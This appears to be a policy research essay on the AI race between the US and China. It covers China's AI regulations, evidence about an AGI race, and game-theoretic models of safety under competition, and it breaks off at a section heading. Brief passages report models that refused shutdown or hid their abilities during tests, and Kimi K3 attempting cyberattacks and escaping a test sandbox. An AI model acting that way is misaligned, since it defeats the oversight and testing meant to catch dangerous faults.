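So far a month of lead has meant a month of progress at today's rate, but recursive self-improvement would make it worth more. Suppose the United States reaches a point where AI triples the speed of research, and China reaches the same point eight months later. American companies would make 24 months' worth of progress at today's rate before China caught up to that point. If three delays had already cut the lead to 3.5 months, they would make only 10.5 months' worth. The delays would then reduce American progress in that period by 13.5 months' worth instead of 4.5.

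China might also slow down less when America does. Companies that use their best models mainly to build the next ones may release them later or not at all, which would leave Chinese companies with less to copy and reduce *k*. This is the best reason to resist repeated waits, and it may apply soon. According to tilmanr and Schaeffer, recent evidence suggests that AI may advance sooner than people had expected.

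Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. Progress usually gets harder as a technology matures, and faster research would still need chips and electricity. Once China's systems could also improve themselves, China would speed up too. These are reasons to expect the gap to stop growing eventually, but it could still do harm before then. In the example, China is two years behind when its own research begins to speed up.

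Faster research also makes skipping a safety test more dangerous. If AI triples the speed of research, a company that skips a 2.5-month test will make as much progress in that time as it would in 7.5 months at today's rate. By then, it may have used a model with hidden faults to build the next one. Whether the test is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to find such a fault and whether anyone could correct the fault later.

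### Does arriving first make a country safer?

The third assumption Abiri rejects is that a fast, lightly regulated lead improves national security on balance. Abiri argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to hacking and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. Rivals can also benefit from American models without catching up. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people in China, Russia and Iran had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and described five cases in which users' work could have supported biological weapons. Better safeguards on American models can therefore deny rivals some of those benefits.

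But limiting who can use a model prevents misuse only while few other models have the same abilities. When British and American officials tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems, and its developer, Moonshot, planned to let anyone download it. If a Chinese open model matches an American one after seven months, limits on who can use the American model protect the public for about seven months. Software companies can make many repairs in that time, and a longer lead would let them make more, so people who want safeguards against misuse have their own reason to care about the lead.

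Safeguards against losing control of an AI system, however, keep their value whatever China does, because a company that builds a system it cannot control endangers its own country first. An army gains nothing from a powerful weapon it cannot control, so Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment is hardest to defend on this point.

A lead in AI is also unlikely to bring the United States a decisive military victory. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. If China believed the United States was about to gain that ability, it might strike first. The United States could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering China, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and no official who talks of winning the race has publicly proposed any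 of these.

A lead is much more useful for defence, because it gives people time to fix certain kinds of software flaws while only American companies can find them. But that benefit depends on companies testing their models well enough to know what they can do, and telling the government when the results are alarming. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much the same testing and reporting.

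## Do China's own rules slow its AI companies?

China had been enforcing AI rules for nearly three years when President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the day DeepSeek released R1. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations in China and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Yet people who argue that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead often assume that Chinese companies face few rules of their own. David Sacks said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

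### What Chinese companies must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has regulated one technology at a time and reused tools from earlier rules in later ones. Four of the main sets of binding rules took effect between 2022 and September 2025, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*. Two broader measures followed in 2026, but neither is binding so far.

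| Date | Subject | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register algorithms that can shape public opinion and pass a security assessment | Binding |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media, such as cloned voices and faces | Label the output; register and pass an assessment if the service can shape public opinion | Binding |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Test and register models before launch, vet training data, remove illegal output | Binding |
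| September 2025 | Labelling | Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Binding |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Grade risks and guard against loss of control | Guidance |
| November 2026 | Planned legislation on the whole life of a model | Manage risks; disclose incidents and security flaws | Announced, not yet law |

The early rules grew out of concern about what people saw online. In April 2018, the news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores because it had circulated content the authorities considered inappropriate. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed an algorithm that recommended whatever was popular, regardless of whether it was true. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang identifies fear of losing control over public discussion as the main reason China regulated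 AI so early.

China's most demanding AI rules are those for generative AI. Before a public launch, a developer must test its model with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. Sheehan reports that the model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Developers screen their training data in a similar way. Zhang regards the assessment as a licence to launch, which no other country required when the rules appeared.

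China has since added rules for narrower problems. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, treating emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, according to the University of Cologne.

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), is much closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that refused to shut down and models that hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

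Companies don't have to follow the framework, but they have reason to read it. National standards draw on it, and industry rules draw on those standards, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. China has already begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

The legislation announced on 3 November would go further by covering models from development to operation. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to ease the burden on companies, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*.

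### How the generative AI rules became milder

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final text in July. Few CAC regulations have changed so much between draft and final text, according to MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*.

The change of scope mattered most. The final rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they exclude research and development and models that companies use internally. A hospital's diagnostic model or a factory's control system therefore doesn't need approval under these rules.

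The CAC also replaced several guarantees with a duty to make an effort. According to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the draft required developers to ensure that their training data was authentic, accurate, objective and diverse, which is practically impossible for data collected from the internet. The final version requires "effective measures to improve" the data's quality. The CAC deleted another clause, which had required the output itself to be "true and accurate", according to the International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services*.

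The final rules also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and a ban on profiling users from what they type. The fines would have mattered little to a company like Alibaba, and regulators can still suspend a service. A few provisions became stricter. For example, inspectors can now demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft required only descriptions of them.

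Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. According to MERICS, the government also wanted Chinese companies to catch up, and strict rules would have held them back further after American chip export controls made it harder for them to train models. If MERICS is right, fear of a foreign rival softened AI rules in Beijing too, although some of the duties the CAC relaxed served censorship at least as much as public safety.

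### Is the leniency deliberate?

Zhang argues that China is lenient on purpose, and that its AI laws serve largely to signal what the government wants and to coordinate ministries, local governments and industry. The final 2023 rules fit this description well because they signal that the government wants companies to invest in AI. They encourage companies to develop their own chips and algorithms, promise wider access to public data and call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation.

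The government also has its own reasons to regulate the industry lightly. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their facial recognition systems, so strict rules would hurt its own projects. Zhang adds that the economy had slumped in 2023, and that harms such as job losses and discrimination did not yet threaten political stability. Zhang concludes that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, while the rules offer the Chinese public little protection.

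Sheehan considers the same rules the heaviest in the world. Sheehan and Zhang can both be right, because the rules are strict about political content and much looser about harm to individuals. Zhang's claim about protection is now too strong, though, because it predates the labelling rules and the measures on AI companions, which do protect users.

More recent documents support the claim about strategy. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" in the framework's opening principles. In late November 2026, the National Data Administration proposed letting AI companies cite reasonable precautions as grounds for reducing or escaping legal liability, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026).

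This leniency may not last. Zhang describes a cycle in which Chinese regulators leave an industry alone, suddenly crack down and then relax again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. Alibaba and Tencent grew under light rules until 2020, when regulators began a crackdown on technology companies that wiped out more than $1 trillion of market value. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says the crackdown badly damaged investors' confidence and seems to have entrenched the largest firms.

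That was a heavy cost, but it came from abrupt enforcement against internet platforms, so it is weak evidence of what testing AI models would cost. AI may even have gained from the crackdown. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that China used it to push large platforms towards core technologies, including AI and driverless cars.

### What the rules have cost

The generative AI rules slowed some companies. Sheehan reports that some waited several months to learn whether they could launch, and that others turned to industrial uses after seeing the requirements. But the wait varied widely. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval, according to Sun and Zeng.

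The rules exempt research, so companies could keep training their next models while they waited. This helps explain how they progressed rapidly despite waits of several months. The wait has probably also become easier to plan for. Sheehan says regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and that years of reviewing test results have made enforcement quicker and more reasonable.

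As in Europe, large companies can comply more easily. Mint's article names Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as likely beneficiaries, though it adds that clear limits reduce the risk of building a business on something Beijing later forbids. The rules have not closed the market to newcomers. A Bloomberg Intelligence count, cited in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), puts the number of large language models in China at nearly 1,000. Stanford's AI Index credits Chinese institutions with 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States. Neither count includes products that companies abandoned because of the rules.

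Nobody can observe how fast Chinese AI would have advanced without these rules, and the United States was tightening its chip controls over the same period. Sheehan argues only that regulation and competitiveness are compatible. On this view, capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy, and China's rules did not cause its success.

Sheehan overstates that success when he writes that China "largely caught up". Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged the US by an average of seven months since 2023, which suggests that Chinese companies have kept pace with American ones but have not caught up. Keeping pace was still an achievement, because the gap had looked likely to grow when the rules took effect.

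China's experience is a weaker guide for the United States than Sheehan's closing advice to "just look at China" suggests. Chinese companies can make up some lost time by distilling American models, but the leading American company has no better model to distill. A rule that slows Chinese companies only a little could therefore slow that company more.

### Is Beijing racing to general AI?

Many American officials and executives believe that China is racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. As early as 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer.

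The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive power through AGI a "dangerous fiction", because acting on it could start the race it describes. As evidence, one of his co-authors points out in Transformer that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The plan focuses on getting factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to use AI, partly to cope with a weak economy and an ageing population. It aims for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

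Chinese officials also tend to describe AI as a general tool. The NDRC has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sheehan told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that the AI+ plan continues this way of thinking.

The Chinese government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, though it backs many supercomputers. Transformer considers centralisation necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. Its absence is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but weaker evidence against a race, because Washington hasn't centralised computing power either. American companies are pursuing AGI mainly with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same.

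The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that an AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

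It is unclear how much of China's emphasis on adoption is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that relying entirely on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the reason, a plentiful supply of chips could change their priorities.

There is also good evidence that Beijing cares about frontier AI. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that China's leaders were acutely worried about falling further behind the United States and were pushing hard to catch up in advanced AI. In January 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told officials that an "epoch-making" technological revolution was near but warned that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. The five-year plan published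 that March mentions exploring paths to general AI.

Some Chinese executives also want to go faster. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the country's developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that worry American companies, according to The Korea Times. When American executives called for a slowdown in September, the state newspaper China Daily described their call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

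Military use is harder to judge. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments in September to be cautious with military AI and avoid an arms race. Such statements reveal little about what China's armed forces are building. A drone that picks out targets doesn't need general intelligence, so a country can pursue military AI intensely without trying to build AGI. The lack of an AGI programme should therefore not reassure anyone worried mainly about Chinese weapons.

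*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), that calls AI a "strategic technology" reshaping the international balance of power. The essay also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival.

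The warning takes up only a few lines of a long essay, which gives more space to poorer countries' lack of access to AI and to complaints about export controls. But it weakens the argument that Chinese officials see AI only as a new kind of electricity. Leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously might slow down because they fear it, or speed up because they fear the United States will get there first.

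The evidence so far suggests that China is competing hard to catch up with American models and put AI to use, but there is little sign that the state is racing to build AGI. A change in the government's priorities might show up first in its spending on computing power or in its willingness to give scarce chips to a few favoured laboratories.

### Content tests and dangerous abilities

China's binding rules mostly control what a model tells the public. American laws on frontier developers address other dangers, such as a model helping somebody attack a power grid. A model could give acceptable answers to 95% of the political questions in a Chinese test and still be very good at hacking, because the test does not measure that ability.

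Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates the gap. The model attempted cyberattacks when British and American officials tested it, and it also got round the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment that the UK's AI Security Institute was using for its tests, according to NDTV. Chinese developers know about such problems. In a recent DeepSeek paper, founder Liang Wenfeng and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times.

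Chinese regulators have begun to act on these risks. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a danger. Outlook India reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China relies on duties like these, state-backed standards and outside testing. Unlike Anthropic, it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

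China's experience is therefore most useful for judging rules that apply at release. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to test and register models before launch, and they have stayed within months of the frontier. Sheehan points out that these duties are far heavier than Trump's June 2026 order, which set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release. China has progressed quickly under a compulsory programme, so the United States seems unlikely to lose its lead because of such a light one.

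China offers much less evidence about limits on research, such as Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one, because the 2023 rules don't cover such research. The legislation announced in November is meant to cover how companies develop models as well as how they release them, so it could start to provide that evidence.

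## Why would a race lead to weaker safeguards?

Safety testing takes time, so a developer that fears losing to a rival may do less of it. The rival may then do less too, and both may end up taking more risk than either wanted. Economists and political scientists have built formal models to test this reasoning. It holds in many of the models but not all, and their results differ most on whether the threat of a disaster makes competitors more careful.

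### A race between two teams

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions affect *s*, the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

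Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and both know it. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − 0.2, and would then succeed with about that probability. If B lets A win, B gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. A stays ahead only if losing is at least as good for B as overtaking:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, so s ≤ 0.2 ÷ e

At *e* = 1, A chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At *e* = 0.5, A can choose 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If A chose 0.5 instead, its score would be 0.3, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. B would overtake because its expected payoff would be almost 0.3 if it won, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it lost.

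The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.2 or less, A can be completely safe and still win. This is one reason to want a long American lead, as Anthropic does, and an equally good reason to make losing less frightening.

### What competitors know about each other

Real competitors rarely know each other's capabilities so exactly. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when teams don't know even their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The higher *µ* is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety.

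| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, while teams that know everyone's capability cut corners if they are closely matched. Which of these two cases is worse depends on the enmity between teams and how much capability matters in the race.

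In this model the higher score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, turned the score into a probability instead:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and a 73% chance at *m* = 10. When *m* is low, cutting corners gains a team very little, so teams usually take fewer risks. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy in this case, and more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads decide the race.

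Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Once success looked achievable, the US government spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example is only suggestive, because the United States had also entered the war by then.

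### A rival just behind

In the basic model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer if capabilities are public. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better, and finds that a hostile rival slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up.

A laggard might gamble on an unfinished system if it would otherwise lose. Suppose gambling gives it a 50% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 30% chance of losing to the leader. If it waits, the leader is sure to win safely. With the same payoffs as before, gambling is worth 0.5 + 0.3(1 − *e*) and waiting is worth 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0.9, gambling is worth 0.53 and waiting 0.1, so the laggard gambles. At *e* = 0.2, gambling is worth 0.74 and waiting 0.8, so it waits. A laggard with only a 1%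 chance of winning would wait even at *e* = 0.9. A laggard that caught up would have less reason to gamble, because it would have a fair chance of winning with a safer version.

Holding a rival back, for example with chip export controls, should reduce the danger if the rival is left too far behind to catch up, but could increase it if the rival is hostile and can still catch up. Stafford and colleagues also found that making a very risky technology somewhat safer can backfire, because states that had avoided it may start to use it.

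There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move advanced them one, but each unsafe move raised that player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

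Fernández Domingos and Han expected that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent just before it, which nearly doubled the odds when the players were level and the player's own last move had been safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker. The researchers found these patterns in analyses they added after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. Also, in the game, unlike in the models, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

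### Does a shared disaster deter competitors?

It is tempting to think that competitors would slow down if a disaster would ruin the winner too. But it already does so in the basic model, and teams cut corners anyway. What matters is how much worse a disaster is than defeat. Suppose winning is worth 1, a rival's success is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*d*. The same reasoning as before gives:

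A's safety = 0.2 × (1 + d)

At *d* = 0 A chooses 0.2, at *d* = 3 it chooses 0.8, and at *d* = 4 it can be completely safe.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If losing control would be harmful enough compared with the value of winning, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the harm would be smaller, a state may pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same, and if it would be smaller still, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful losing control has to be for pausing to make sense. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for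 a ban on superintelligence.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion, that a shared disaster does not deter anyone. Suppose a rival will certainly deploy its system if you don't, and the chance of disaster is 20% whoever goes first. If the disaster costs *D* and the loser gets nothing, the choice is:

deploy first: 0.8 × prize − 0.2 × D

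wait: 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × D

Deploying is better by 0.8 × prize however large *D* is, because *D* appears on both lines and cancels out.

*D* cancels only if waiting does nothing to reduce the risk. It no longer cancels if two deployments are riskier than one, or if a few more months of testing would lower the 20%. In an earlier model, mutual restraint can be stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the earlier model covers the choice before a race begins and Tan's covers a race already under way. Tan's result therefore supports seeking an agreement early, but is only weak evidence that one is impossible. Tan also suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize.

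Firms that can watch and respond to each other may hold back without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Risk arises only when the more capable AI gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research, because racing is no longer stable. In between, they may do either. Starting level with safety research, they are jointly better off keeping pace with it if:

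effective risk ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is 0.5 × 20%, or 10% a year. A 10% yearly chance of losing the whole business is very high, so profit alone may not restrain firms that think the risk is lower. Firms that also care about harm to the public would slow down at a lower risk.

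Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden, whereas teams in the basic model are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. Those teams choose only once, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. When firms can respond to each other, openness also lets them notice when a rival speeds up. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months and can change course, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation.

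*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effect of racing. In the model, three laboratories move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they share a limit on research, chosen to give them the best joint result, it takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that racing laboratories would behave as that scenario assumes.

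Gan compares two reasons why laboratories hurry. They want the prize, and most of the extra danger falls on others. Gan finds that, on average, competition for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous depends on the model. In the basic model, they usually do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But Polborn (2025) found in *Competitively Irresponsible* that the danger comes from adding a second competitor, and that adding more reduces recklessness.

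### When racing does not reduce safety

The basic model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work well. If a unit of safety reduces speed by only *t* units, A's safety becomes 0.2 ÷ (*t* × *e*). At *e* = 1, cutting *t* from 1 to 0.25 raises A's safety from 0.2 to 0.8. If safety makes the product better, there is no trade-off between safety and speed.

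Some safeguards slow developers and armies more than others. A coding agent that never deletes its users' files should sell better, so competition for customers encourages that kind of reliability. Few customers would pay more for a model because its developer had checked whether it could help make a biological weapon, so developers under pressure have more reason to skip that test. In war, having a person approve each strike takes time. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

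A single large prize also makes racing more dangerous. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who earn a little at each step and a large prize at the end. In its main example, the prize is 10,000 and each step is worth 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step, far more than the step earnings, so unsafe developers take over unless the risk is very high. If it takes a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01 per step, and careful developers do better even at moderate risk. If AI competition has no finish line, as Arbel and Tokson argue, it is closer to the long race.

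Competition can even make firms too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may hold back a product to learn from a rival's trials at the rival's expense.

### What rules change

The basic model has no regulator. Suppose a law required both A and B to choose a safety level of at least 0.7. A could then choose 0.9 and still just stay ahead, because B could no longer go below 0.7. The chance of disaster would fall to 10%, and A would still win.

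A rule that binds only the leader can backfire. Suppose *e* = 0.5 and only A has to choose at least 0.5. B can now win with a safety level just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 70%. Americans who oppose domestic rules because of China are making this argument, and it is sound if the rules slow developers more than the lead allows. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers are estimated to take about three days off a seven-month lead, which is far too little for the argument to hold.

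Gan is less worried that one-sided restraint would backfire. When one laboratory slows down in that model, its rivals also slow down, but not as much, and the risk falls by less than it would under a common rule. Gan also doubts that the White House accord of September 2026 will slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. Rivals with no government over them can sometimes make a deal that both have reason to keep. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

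Han and colleagues warn that regulating a race can also do harm. In their short race, unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. If everyone is unsafe, they earn on average *s*(1 − *p*) times what they would earn if everyone were safe. Unsafe work is therefore better for the group when *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% if *s* = 1.5.

The behavior that is best for the group may not be the one that spreads. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival and half the prize against a safe one, for a total of half a prize. Unsafe work therefore starts with a threefold advantage, and safe work spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which requires a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would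 be better off if developers were safe, but they choose to be unsafe, so regulation helps. Regulation is unnecessary above 78% and makes developers worse off below 33%.

The thresholds are a poor guide to policy because they are based only on the developers' gains and losses. Han and colleagues report similar results when a setback also harms the other developers, but their calculation leaves out harm to the public. A one-in-three chance of a disaster that killed bystanders would be a strong reason to regulate, whatever the developers earned.

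### How belief in a race can create one

Race framing can change how competitors behave even if the technology stays the same, because they act on how bad they think it would be to lose. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.25, A chooses a safety level of 0.8. If both sides come to believe that "whoever wins AI wins", *e* rises to 1 and A's safety level falls to 0.2. The same happens if A doesn't believe this but thinks B does, because A's safety level is limited by how badly B wants to avoid losing.

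Governments can frighten each other this way without meaning harm. In a security dilemma, one state acts to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Arbel and Tokson argue that race framing "manufactures" a security dilemma over AI, in which each country's extra investment looks aggressive to the other and each new round of spending makes the competition seem more urgent. Even an offer of restraint can look like a trick, as China Daily's reaction to September's appeal for a slowdown showed.

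Beliefs about a rival can create a race only if both countries would be careful when they trusted each other. Suppose each country gets a benefit of 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* expects 4*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it does better by being careful only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 60% it races, even though both countries would prefer that neither did, so officials who lower that estimate from 70% to 60% create a race. But if racing alone gave 5 instead of 3, each country would race whatever it believed about the other, and gentler language would not prevent it.

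Nobody knows which of these games the United States and China are playing. The self-fulfilling argument is more plausible if a disaster would be much worse than losing the race and the winner's advantage would be modest, because those conditions make mutual restraint attractive.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how a mistaken belief can drive an arms build-up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. The United States still increased its total to more than 1,000 by 1965, so correcting the mistake did not end the build-up. This example concerns the number of weapons and doesn't show how carefully either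 side tested them.

According to Fernández Domingos and Han, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race may undermine cooperation on responsible development. Han writes, in work on rewards and punishments for developers, that people may feel obliged to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

Race framing could also weaken safeguards even when nobody in charge believes in it. Arbel and Tokson note that it gives laboratories a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. A company that wants to skip an expensive test can tell legislators that China would not wait, even if its real concern is a domestic competitor.

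## Have appeals to the race weakened laws and company safeguards?

Competition with China is a convenient argument for a company that wants to skip a test, but that doesn't show that the argument influences decisions. Blaming race framing for a weaker safeguard requires evidence that someone made the argument before the decision, that the decision-makers relied on it, and that their other motives explain the outcome less well. A case that meets all three conditions is strong evidence. A case is partial evidence if the decision-makers relied on the argument but could have reached the same result for other reasons, and weak evidence if the decision is easy to explain without it.

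The reasons people give for weakening a safeguard may not be their real ones. A politician may cite competition with China because it sounds better than citing a donor's profits, or leave China out because voters care more about local jobs. A fair assessment also has to count the appeals to the race that failed, because a list of only the safeguards that were weakened would make it look as if such appeals always succeed.

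### How companies have used the argument

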